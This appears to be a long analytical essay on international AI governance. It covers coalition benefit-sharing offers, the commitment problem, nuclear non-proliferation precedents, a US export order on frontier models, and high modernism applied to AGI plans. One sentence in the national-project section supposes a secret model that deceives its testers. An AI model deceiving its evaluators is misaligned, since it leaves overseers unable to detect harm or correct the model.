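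According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This goes further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the new pledge will work. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence without going into what it means.

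The pledge could reduce the risk of an accidental war between automated forces, one of the dangers that Rendall and colleagues describe. It does not slow the development of more powerful models. Bessent said in the same interview that American labs needed to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

China has therefore entered negotiations earlier than the plans of 2024 expected, and on different terms. It is negotiating as a competitor that is a few months behind and has minerals the United States needs, and it has not accepted American leadership in AI or agreed to stop competing. Washington has talked about safety while tightening its chip controls, so Beijing can read its intentions as cooperative or hostile. An incident channel would help each government explain an accident to the other, and shared testing methods might give both a clearer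 idea of the dangers. But each would also need evidence of what the other was building to hold back in a trust game, and none of the reported agreements allows inspectors into a data centre.

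## Offering benefits to other states

A state that accepts the coalition's offer has to give up its own advanced AI project, which it can't easily get back, in return for benefits that would arrive over many years. Aschenbrenner and Amodei describe those benefits in some detail, but they say much less about why the state should expect to keep receiving them once it has given up the project.

### The terms

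Aschenbrenner would give an inner circle of democratic allies some say over how superintelligence is used, and would offer its peaceful benefits to a much wider group of states that would have no vote. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of Situational Awareness, he also offers China and other adversaries a guarantee of "noninterference in their affairs."

Amodei proposes a single, growing coalition that he hopes could offer other states large benefits. His 2024 essay describes a "dream scenario" in which AI helps poor countries grow by 20 per cent a year, which he calculates would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person within 5 to 10 years. Under the terms in his June 2026 essay, members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely, defend each other against hostile AI, and align their rules for approving new drugs. They would also need safeguards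 against AI-powered repression, though Amodei says each country would keep "full authority over its own affairs". These two conditions are hard to combine, because the safeguards would limit what a member's own police and army could do.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), published a month after *Situational Awareness*, gives the most detailed version of the bargain. Members would commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing its benefits, and stopping non-members from undercutting the agreement. O'Keefe, a former OpenAI employee, thinks control over AI chips could support the agreement, much as control over highly enriched uranium supports the nuclear rules. He wants the countries that would receive benefits to help write the terms from the start.

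| | Aschenbrenner's wider offer | Amodei's coalition | Chips for Peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state gets | Peaceful benefits; a promise of no attack | Chips, trade, new medicines, shared defence | A choice of model access, computing capacity, training or cash |
| What it gives up | Its superintelligence project; some dual-use applications | Freedom to set its own AI safety rules; AI-powered repression | Lax regulation; chip sales to non-members |
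| Who can join | Democracies and non-democracies | Democracies first, then others that meet the standards | Most states, perhaps including non-democracies |
| Who judges a breach | Not stated; the United States would enforce the rules | Not stated | International experts, other members, and powerful states using their own intelligence |
| What happens if the coalition stops paying | Not stated | Not stated | Expulsion in theory, but the leading members control the chips |

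A later proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would give an international agency more of this role. The agency would certify each country's AI regulation, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs together. The agency could withhold chips from an importer that broke the rules, but it would have little power over the countries that make the chips.

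### Why the coalition might stop paying

While a country still has an AI project, the coalition has a reason to offer it benefits to stop. Once the project closes, its researchers find other work and its models fall out of date. Restarting could take years, during which the coalition would keep getting stronger. A new American president could then cut the benefits or demand further concessions, and the country could do very little to resist.

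Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Even a sincere promise isn't believable if whoever makes it will later have the power and a reason to break it. Aschenbrenner uses similar reasoning to reject an arms control treaty for superintelligence, which he thinks would be unstable because whoever cheated first could gain a decisive advantage. But he does not apply this reasoning to the promises of a coalition that would already have that advantage.

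The coalition would have some reasons to keep its word. Other states would be watching how it treated the first ones to sign. If AI made it as rich as Amodei hopes, the benefits might cost it very little. It might still need a partner's minerals or factories. But its reputation would matter less after most countries had joined, and superintelligence might find substitutes for the minerals. Even if the benefits cost little, the coalition could cut a country off to punish its government for an unrelated dispute.

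The recipient could cheat too, by keeping a secret project. O'Keefe worries that a country might accept chips and model weights and then leave the agreement without returning them. The coalition could respond with sanctions or force, but the recipient has no comparable way to punish the coalition.

### A worked example

Suppose a middle-sized country could build modest AI of its own, worth 4 points to it. Closing that project and accepting the coalition's offer is worth 10 points if the coalition keeps its word, but −10 if the coalition then cuts the country off, because it would have no advanced AI while others do. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the decision depends on how likely the country thinks the coalition is to keep its word.

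If the chance of betrayal is *q*, the offer is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 10 − 20*q*. This is more than 4, the value to the country of building its own AI, only when *q* is below 30 per cent. If the country's officials put *q* at 40 per cent, the offer is worth 2, so they build their own AI.

Three guarantees could change their minds.

One guarantee is to let the country keep chips and a copy of the model on its own territory, so that a cut-off would stop new deliveries but leave it with what it already had. If being betrayed is then worth 0 to the country instead of −10, the offer is worth 6. O'Keefe has most reason to fear this guarantee, since the country could leave with the chips. He mentions mechanisms built into chips that could prevent risky uses. But if the supplier could also use them to turn the chips off, being betrayed would again be worth −10 to the country.

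The coalition can offer members a vote, so that it cannot cut off a member unless the other members agree. If this halves the chance of betrayal to 20 per cent, the offer is again worth 6. Forethought takes Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964, as a model for a multinational AGI project. An American company held a majority of Intelsat's votes at first, but the permanent agreement of 1973 capped each member's share at 40 per cent. The United States could then no longer win a vote alone, though small members could still be outvoted. Voting rights would be worth much less if one country held all the data centres and could ignore the result.

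The deal could be carried out in stages. The country closes half of its project in return for half of the benefits, and closes the rest only if those benefits arrive. If the coalition cheats at the first stage, the country still has half a project, worth 2, and suffers half the harm, −5, for a total of −3. The offer is then worth 4.8. This assumes that half a project is worth half as much as a whole one, though it may be worth less. It also assumes that a dishonest coalition would cheat early, but a patient one would deliver the first half, wait for the country to close everything and then stop. A deal renewed every few years that let the country keep a working research team would protect the country better, because there would be no final stage.

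| Arrangement | Value if betrayed | Chance of betrayal | Value of the offer | Accepts if the chance of betrayal is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | −10 | 40% | 2 | 30% |
| Chips at home | 0 | 40% | 6 | 60% |
| A vote | −10 | 20% | 6 | 30% |
| Two stages | −3 | 40% | 4.8 | 46% |

The answer also depends on what the country could build alone. A poor country whose own project would be worth nothing would accept even the bare promise at a 40 per cent chance of betrayal, because the promise's expected value of 2 is better than 0. If China valued its own AI at 9, it would accept a bare promise only if it put the chance of betrayal below 5 per cent, and having chips at home would raise that threshold to just 10 per cent. A weak offer would therefore attract mainly the countries least likely to build dangerous AI.

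A more generous offer can make up for some distrust. If the benefits were worth 20 instead of 10, the middle-sized country would accept a bare promise even if the chance of betrayal were as high as 53 per cent. But Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* that controllable tool AI could do almost everything people now want from AI. If he is right, countries could get most of the benefits without superintelligence, and the coalition would have less to offer.

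### Atoms for Peace and India's bomb

Offering nuclear assistance in exchange for non-proliferation has a more mixed record than Aschenbrenner suggests when he calls it "the only path that's been shown to work".

President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace at the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He feared a future in which the nuclear powers were "doomed malevolently to eye each other indefinitely across a trembling world". *Updating the 'Atoms for Peace' bargain for the new nuclear age* (Nephew and Bowen, 2025) cites this line in its case for renewing the bargain. Eisenhower wanted the nuclear powers to contribute uranium to an international agency, which would put it to peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but it never became the large fuel bank he described. The United States shared most of its technology through separate agreements with dozens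 of countries. It supplied research reactors and enriched uranium, trained foreign scientists and declassified a great deal of information.

Recipients promised not to use this help for weapons, but the early agreements did not require them to give up weapons altogether. Canada supplied India with the CIRUS research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier had secured proper inspections. India made plutonium in the reactor and separated it in its own plant. It exploded a device in May 1974 and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

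The suppliers then tightened their rules, and India also complained that the United States had broken a promise. In 1963 the United States had agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station for 30 years, but a 1978 American law made such exports conditional on inspections of all a country's nuclear sites. India refused the inspections, and France took over the supply in the early 1980s. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their restrictions, giving it access to civilian nuclear trade even though it had kept its weapons.

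Researchers disagree about how often civilian nuclear help has led to weapons. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann studied civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats. In work from the same year, Matthew Kroenig attributed the spread of weapons to a narrower kind of help, such as bomb designs or plants for enriching uranium and separating plutonium. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He thinks such programmes make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

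These findings can be partly reconciled, because a power station that runs on imported fuel is much less useful for making a bomb than a plant that makes the fuel. For AI, the closest equivalent would be giving countries access to finished models while withholding the weights and the largest training clusters. That would reduce the risk that worries O'Keefe, but it would also leave recipients dependent on a supplier who could cut them off, as happened to India at Tarapur.

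### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, attached stricter conditions to civilian nuclear help. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and promised them "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

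Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspectors report breaches by states without nuclear weapons to a board of 35 countries, which can refer an offender to the UN Security Council. The five recognised nuclear states have a veto there, so they can protect themselves and friendly states. No inspectors or board judge whether the five are keeping their own promise to disarm.

The five argue that they have made progress, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Many other members reply that all the nuclear states are modernising their arsenals and show no intention of giving them up. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion, not just hold them. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear state has joined it. The last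 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

The members without nuclear weapons had more leverage at first, because the NPT was due to run for only 25 years. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for further commitments on disarmament. In terms of the worked example, they gave up a staged deal for a permanent one, and many of them have regretted it.

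India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Jaswant Singh, then a senior adviser to India's prime minister, defended the country's 1998 nuclear tests by arguing that the treaty permanently divided the world into states that could have nuclear weapons and states that could not. Aschenbrenner's wider offer would create a similar division over superintelligence.

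Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in the 1960s. It is hard to know how much the benefits contributed, because the United States also promised military protection to allies such as Germany and Japan, and put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons work in the 1970s. Aschenbrenner himself says the regime was "ultimately underwritten by American military power".

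Promises not to attack have a worse record. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, Britain and the United States pledged in 1994 to respect its borders, and Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. Libya abandoned its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and a NATO-backed uprising overthrew its government in 2011. A state offered "noninterference" would remember both cases.

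### What the United States has offered

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, described a "strategy of control" that would keep the most advanced AI within a small club of US allies. The Biden administration came close to this in January 2025 with a rule on exports of chips and model weights. It put close allies in one group with almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes such as China and Russia in another, and most of the world in between (Carnegie Endowment 2025). The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, just before it took effect.

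Trump's approach is closer to ordinary trade. A July 2025 executive order created a programme to export American AI as a complete package, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Groups of companies put the packages together, and the government helps with financing. A buyer does not have to give up its own AI project. In his June essay, Amodei criticises the "common instinct" to treat AI this way, because he expects AI to change the balance of power far more than the internet or telecommunications did.

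CNAS (2025), a Washington defence think tank, sees trade as a way to support non-proliferation. It recommends helping other countries get useful AI applications, partly to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute", so that they feel less need to build their own. It also wants security measures on data centres in the Gulf to keep the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in computing power. A country that chose American AI for convenience would become just as dependent on it as one that had promised not to build its own frontier compute.

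The Pax Silica declaration of December 2025 looks more like a coalition. It commits its signatories to work with the United States on a secure supply chain for AI, including minerals, chips and data centres, but it is not a binding treaty. Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, four months after Israel bombed Qatar's capital. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) takes this as a sign that AI can achieve "what decades of diplomacy could not". The two countries' joining is good evidence that countries want a place in the supply chain. But Qatar is a monarchy, so membership does not depend on the democratic standards Amodei has in mind, and the declaration does not call for anyone to give up an AI project.

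Even close allies do not automatically get access to American computing power. Britain and Australia, America's partners in the AUKUS defence pact, lack access to the infrastructure of the Genesis Mission, according to War on the Rocks, which argues that Washington should offer them the same research agreements it offers American companies. In May 2026, Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found no coordinated democratic coalition.

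### The Mythos order

In June 2026 the allies found out how quickly Washington could withdraw access to a frontier model. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its most advanced models, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to ensure compliance, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government worried that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find security flaws in software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls of this kind.

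Britain had been one of the few countries allowed to evaluate Mythos early on. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and Washington replied that there was "zero chance". The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also lost access. Some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept a preview version, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

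The US government restored access to Americans first, letting a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again in late June, according to *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Hürriyet Daily News). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, after negotiations described in *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

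The order lasted only 18 days and responded to a specific safety concern. It broke no agreement, because the United States had never promised its allies access. But a country relying on goodwill always lacks such a promise. The order gave British officials who had thought a cut-off very unlikely reason to raise their estimate, and in the worked example a modest rise can be enough to make a country build its own AI.

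### How other countries see the offer

In Britain, the order set off a debate about dependence. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, asked whether the country was ready to be "cut out of the latest technology". Koopman (2026), in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, reported growing fears of an American "kill switch". Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, concluded that the government could not rely on allies and should do more to fund British technology.

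Other Europeans still wanted access to American models. Before the NATO summit in July, Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, said that "AI is fundamentally changing the threat landscape" and that allies could use every capability available to their adversaries if they moved first. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes European governments demanding access while building their own defence AI. That makes sense as a negotiating position, because a country with an alternative can hold out for better terms.

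Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that his country was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) suggests that "bridge powers", capable countries outside the two AI superpowers, could avoid this choice by pooling specialist data, sharing the expensive early stage of training and betting on research that does not depend on having the most chips. They could also specialise in reliable AI for industries that need to control their own tools.

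If pooling resources raised the value of the middle-sized country's own AI from 4 to 6, the country would accept a promise alone only if it thought the chance of betrayal was below 20 per cent. The coalition would then have to offer better guarantees. But bridge powers that pooled resources would still need US-designed chips, and each would have to trust the others to keep paying. China's open-weight models are a cheaper alternative. They are a few months behind the American frontier, but nobody can take back a copy that a government has downloaded.

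Poorer countries have mostly asked for access to AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that good governance meant "access to all, especially in the Global South", where computing power, talent, data and money were scarcest. Two months later, Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, warned at a summit in Kigali that Africa must not fall behind and have to catch up again. Neither leader was asking to join another country's security strategy. O'Keefe acknowledges that some people in the Global South feel the IAEA's assistance programmes have fallen short, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

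The worked example suggests why these countries need guarantees written in early. They have the least to lose by signing, so they might accept poor terms and would then have little to bargain with. Forethought wants countries outside a multinational AGI project to receive "major benefits and credible reassurance". In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, one argument for including several countries is that a formal benefit-sharing agreement would be more likely than under a US-only project.

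### Could AI benefits make autocracies democratic?

Amodei hopes that AI will eventually favour democracy within countries as well as between them. He expects better health, education and mental health to increase support for democracy. He also imagines people in repressive states having an AI adviser that their government could not block and that is as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. He admits that the struggle would be long and that victory is not assured.

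*Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) describes this plan in two steps. Democracies would first offer China the civilian benefits of AI if it stopped its aggression towards Taiwan and other neighbours. They would then use AI to defeat Chinese censorship, so that citizens could learn about democracy and build a movement for reform. Corr admits this may sound unlikely, and thinks it depends on democracies having a monopoly on the most powerful AI.

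History gives limited support to the idea that prosperity would liberalise autocracies. Amodei himself recalls that American policymakers expected trade to liberalise China, which "very much didn't happen". *Income and Democracy* (2008), by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, found that rich countries are more likely to be democratic, but that the link disappears after controlling for lasting differences between countries. An autocracy could also accept new medicines while still blocking foreign chatbots. Uncensored information might have more effect than money, but the coalition would have to get it past a government with capable AI of its own.

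Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, objects to the premise that democracies are the good side, and calls Amodei's view of international relations "shockingly simplistic". It points to the military actions of the US government, which would lead his coalition. Someone who prefers democracy to dictatorship can still accept part of this criticism, because a country deciding whether to trust the coalition has to judge how its leading member behaves.

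The plan also makes the commitment problem worse. The Chinese Communist Party would see an American campaign to break its censorship and encourage an opposition movement as a betrayal, and Corr has written publicly that this campaign would follow the deal. Aschenbrenner's guarantee of noninterference would rule out such a campaign. A coalition that wanted Beijing to sign would probably have to give that guarantee and accept that the benefits of AI might help the party stay in power.

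## Do the plans fit Scott's account of high modernism?

Corr hopes to use AI to defeat Chinese censorship and build a movement for reform, which amounts to a plan to change the government of more than a billion people. Few of the planners Scott wrote about were so ambitious, though he did not object to ambition itself. He blamed the worst disasters on the combination of a confident ideology, a state free to act on it and a society too weak to resist. He also thought that a private sphere, a private economy and, above all, representative institutions had often protected liberal democracies. By these criteria, the national project and the coalition plan fare differently, and both look worse from outside the countries that would run them.

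### Critics who come close to the charge

In *High Modernism made our world* (2024), the political scientist Henry Farrell uses Scott's ideas to criticize the technology industry. He compares the planners of the 1960s with Silicon Valley entrepreneurs who expect algorithms to make the world more efficient and harmonious. Both groups trust what Scott calls techne, knowledge that people can write down as precise rules, and neglect metis, the practical knowledge that farmers or craftsmen pick up through long experience. Farrell's main example is Facebook, and he does not discuss government AGI projects.

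James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes a similar complaint about rule by experts in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, though he does not mention Scott. He argues that company heads make AGI seem inevitable. Their predictions attract investors and researchers, and governments put off regulation for fear of handicapping their own firms. The predictions then start to come true because of the money and researchers they attracted. Meanwhile, people stop asking whether anyone should build AGI and leave the decision to "a small group of technologists". Rivalry with China makes this worse, because national security becomes "another trump card against democratic deliberation".

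O'Sullivan also points out that forecasters have placed human-level AI a couple of decades away since the mid-twentieth century. That record is a weaker reason for doubt now that AI has begun solving famous open problems in mathematics. But his argument about inevitability doesn't depend on AGI being distant. As Karpf writes, "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", and people can still choose who builds AGI even if it is close.

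In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, criticizes the community of people worried about AI risk, which includes him. He calls it "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its members intend. Its members raise large sums, seek influence in governments and try to keep research and model weights secret. Outsiders can't check their motives, so they judge these actions by the effect on the balance of power and push back.

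In a later addition, Ngo warns against thinking it is one's job to "ensure" that things go well. People who think this way start trying to control others, who might be "unreasonable enough to screw up your plan". Those others resist, which makes the planner more worried and leads the planner to seek more control. Ngo would exempt only the US president from this advice, "and maybe not even then". A planned endgame seems especially prone to this cycle, because each step depends on the success of the one before it, and somebody could refuse at any step.

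Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that the public never agreed to the race to AGI: "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." Lovely was writing about an Axios report that top AI executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. In reply to the report, Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said he had always called for legitimate democratic processes to govern it. Lovely also cites an old Anthropic slide, made public through a lawsuit, that described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

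None of these critics applies Scott's elements and barriers to a national AGI project or to the entente strategy, so the application that follows is new. Scott himself died in July 2024, about six weeks after *Situational Awareness* came out.

### The national project

Aschenbrenner shares some habits of mind with Scott's planners. He trusts a small group, describing the AI researchers of San Francisco as "among the few with situational awareness, who understand what they are building". He puts dates on his predictions, writing that "by 2030, we will have summoned superintelligence". He also dismisses nearly all the rest of AI politics as "a sideshow" compared with whether the government project will be competent.

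Scott argues in *Authoritarian High Modernism* that planners who feel sure of a distant benefit discount it less, which makes sacrifices easier to justify. In Aschenbrenner's plan, researchers would accept constant monitoring and the American economy would go on a "wartime footing" to make chips. A reader who thought superintelligence might take 30 years would find these sacrifices much harder to accept.

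But Aschenbrenner has no design for society. Nyerere's officials could say where the houses and fields of a new village would go. Aschenbrenner wants the country to "survive and stabilize an incredibly volatile period", after which he expects "a private, pluralistic, market-based, flourishing ecosystem" of civilian uses. He is confident about what is coming but pessimistic about how officials will handle it, and similar pessimism would have made it hard for Tanzanian officials to order farmers to move. He expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted" and writes that "Perhaps, nobody is up for this task."

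Aschenbrenner's respect for old institutions doesn't fit Scott's account either. High modernists wanted to replace what Scott calls the "accidental, irrational deposit of historical practice" with something rational. Aschenbrenner makes the Burkean argument that American institutions deserve trust because they have lasted. But AI might replace the officials and soldiers those institutions depend on.

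American society would not be helpless when such a project began. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon in 2026 and win in one court, and AI workers could organise in public. Scott's revolutionary governments usually took over societies already broken by war or by the fall of the old regime. An AGI project would probably do the weakening itself, first by absorbing the independent labs and classifying their work, and later by automating the jobs of people who might object. The third element, a society too weak to resist, would therefore be missing when Congress voted for the project but could be present a few years later, when voting against the project would be much harder.

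Some of the barriers would hold better than others. Mainly the project's staff would lose privacy, unless the government later used its AI to monitor everyone else. One industry in the private economy would lose its independence. Congress would have to fund the project, and Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm its leaders. But elections restrain planners only if voters can see what has gone wrong, as they can in a famine. If a secret model deceived its testers, nobody outside the project would notice until the model did damage.

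The USCC's recommendation fits less well than Aschenbrenner's plan, because the commissioners proposed no new order for society or for the world.

### The coalition plan

Scott draws a distinction that separates Amodei from Aschenbrenner. Before the nineteenth century, he writes, states mostly aimed to increase the ruler's wealth and power. A healthier, better-educated population was useful because it paid more tax and supplied better soldiers. Governments then came to see people's welfare as an end in itself, which gave officials a reason to try to improve every part of life. Aschenbrenner's project emphasizes survival and military strength, so it belongs mostly to the older tradition.

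Amodei's 2024 essay belongs to the newer one. He hopes that within 5 to 10 years AI could help defeat most diseases, lift billions of people out of poverty and make liberal democracy "the form of government that the whole world wants to adopt". He calls this vision "overdetermined", because different attempts to imagine a good world seem to end up in roughly the same place. He thinks humanity was already heading there and AI offers a chance to arrive sooner. Scott finds a similar faith in continuous progress among nineteenth-century engineers and reformers.

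In a January 2026 essay, Amodei raised the possibility that "autocracy is simply not a form of government that people can accept" once powerful AI exists. He compared autocracy to feudalism, which became unworkable after the industrial revolution. He introduces the idea as a stronger version of a milder proposal, an international taboo against uses of AI such as mass surveillance and propaganda. He says only that it is "possible" to hold this view and that the AI age "could" make democracy the only viable system. Near the start of the essay, he also says that nothing in it is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood".

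Elsewhere in the same essay he is less tentative. He wants a coalition that leads in AI to "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses, and he supports using democracies' intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A government that accepted the strong view of autocracy and had the military superiority of the 2024 plan would have a standing reason to interfere in much of the world. Scott writes that in high-modernist thinking, those who refuse the plan must be "educated to its benefits or else swept aside". Amodei proposes nothing so harsh, but the officials who ran such a coalition would not have to share his caution.

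Anthropic has stated the goal more mildly, writing in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* that democracies must lead in AI and "can shape the rules and norms that govern these systems". Every alliance hopes to influence international rules, so this alone is weak evidence of high modernism.

Scott might have approved of a good deal in Amodei's writing. Amodei admits that his political hopes "may be unrealistically utopian". He wants governments to intervene "as surgically as possible" because regulations often backfire, and he rejects the idea that no action is too extreme when humanity is at stake. He also distrusts neat theories about how AI must behave, after more than a decade of dealing with its "messiness". This is an argument from metis, although it also implies that the people who build AI are best placed to judge it.

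In a footnote to his 2024 essay, Amodei writes that the economy has an "irreducible complexity that has to be managed in a mostly decentralized manner." Scott gives a similar reason for why the private economy acts as a barrier. Amodei does not know how people will earn a living once AI can do almost everything, and he expects that finding out will take a lot of experimentation. He also wants progressive taxes to spread the gains. Scott describes an earlier generation of engineers and managers who hoped that higher output would end the need to argue about who got what.

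The same footnote contains an objection from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who told Amodei that large companies such as Walmart and Uber are beginning to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. If powerful AI did this for a whole economy, governments would have a weaker practical reason to leave markets alone. Farrell asks a related question, whether language models could make planning wiser or just make planners more confident. These models do not work by fixed rules and might capture some of the tacit knowledge that earlier planners missed. Farrell leaves the question open, and it matters for both plans because both assume AI far more capable than the models he was writing about.

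Amodei also treats politics as more than an obstacle. In June 2026 he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the "wise but ponderous" talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, whom two hobbits have to rouse before his forest is gone. He wants legislatures to move faster and has proposed laws for them to pass. In November he wrote that the risks of AI depend on the choices of its builders and of "the societies that govern it". He would also leave the labs independent and ban the government from using AI for mass surveillance at home, so his plan fits Scott's account poorly inside the coalition's own countries.

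Scott's account fits the plans better outside the countries running the projects. The barriers he describes protect people who can vote against the planners, sue them or embarrass them in the newspapers. About 4 per cent of the world's population lives in the United States, and an American president has no electoral reason to worry about how an AI settlement works out in Nigeria or Vietnam. Aschenbrenner's wider offer has the same problem, because the states that accept it would get no say over superintelligence.

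Scott includes colonial governments among those most attracted to high modernism, and some of them answered to parliaments at home. One of his examples is the Gezira scheme, a vast irrigated farming project that British officials ran in Sudan. Sudanese farmers could not vote in British elections. Scott calls the mixture of good intentions and authoritarian power behind such projects "welfare colonialism." A coalition of democracies would not own colonies, and most countries could at first refuse its offer of benefits in return for closing their own AI projects. But a country that accepted would lose much of its power to refuse later demands.

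Current Affairs suggests that people with more historical awareness than Amodei might shudder at the word "entente". The Entente was the alliance that fought Germany in the First World War, and Scott traces twentieth-century high modernism to the German side.

### Does national security change the verdict?

Scott thinks there is a strong case that high modernism was born in Germany's mobilization for the First World War, though he admits that naming any single birthplace is rather arbitrary. Walther Rathenau, an engineer who headed the electrical company AEG, took charge of the Office of War Raw Materials after the fighting began in 1914. The British blockade had cut off many imports, and Rathenau saw that the war effort depended on planned rationing of materials and transport. He built a planned economy step by step, and officials came to control prices, traffic and civilian rations as well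 as arms production. Scott credits this planning with keeping the German armies supplied long after most observers had expected them to collapse.

Aschenbrenner's reliance on private companies does not show that his plan isn't high modernist, because Rathenau also ran a private company and worked through others. The owners of those companies kept legal ownership, but Rathenau thought that large firms had outgrown their "ostensibly private owners". Aschenbrenner similarly expects a venture of private companies that is "functionally" part of the national security state.

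Yet Scott allows that a war may leave no alternative to planning. He sees an element of force majeure in how Britain and the United States came to run their wartime economies directly. But he says such plans still assume a "truly heroic" degree of certainty about the future, and that governments have often had to change or abandon them.

A defender of the national project could use this concession. Aschenbrenner writes that managing an intelligence explosion would be "more like fighting a war" than like ordinary regulation. If he is right about the speed and the danger, an elected government may have to concentrate resources and decide quickly, and it would be unfair to call that high modernism.

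However, the United States is not at war with China, and Germany in 1914 could not end its shortage by agreeing with its rivals to slow down. The emergency in the AGI plans comes partly from the race that the plans would intensify. The AI emergency also might not have a recognisable end, as a war does.

Scott worried most about the lesson people drew from the war economy. Engineers and politicians across Europe had seen what planning could do in an emergency, and they imagined applying the same energy to popular welfare. Rathenau saw the wartime partnership of firms, experts and the state as the outline of a progressive peacetime society. Lenin took the German war economy as a model for a socialist one. Planning had been justified as necessary during the war, but its admirers kept it after the need had passed.

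Aschenbrenner's plan similarly combines an emergency goal, winning the race, with a much longer-lasting settlement in which American leadership enforces limits on other countries' AI. He needs a separate argument for the settlement. Public demand would not be enough, because according to Scott, citizens seeking help and protection supported nearly all the high-modernist schemes of the nineteenth century.

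Two historical cases show what can happen when a government combines security with improvement. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and develop farming and industry across parts of seven southern states. The law also gave national defence as a purpose, since the government already owned a dam and an explosives works in the valley from the First World War. Scott wrote a chapter on the TVA for *Seeing Like a State*, cut it for length, and published it in 2006 as *High Modernist Social Engineering*. He lists David Lilienthal, one of the TVA's first directors, among the leading high modernists. Lilienthal later helped write the proposal behind the Baruch Plan and became the first head of America's civilian atomic programme.

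The TVA's dams displaced about 15,000 families. Landowners received payment, while tenants often got little or nothing. The early leaders also hoped to reshape rural life, and built a model town, Norris, which excluded Black residents. But private power companies fought the authority in court, and Congress watched its budget. The sociologist Philip Selznick showed in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) that established farm organisations gained strong influence over its agricultural work. Over time the TVA became mainly a producer of electricity. Democratic institutions had narrowed the plan, though they served people with land and votes much better than those without.

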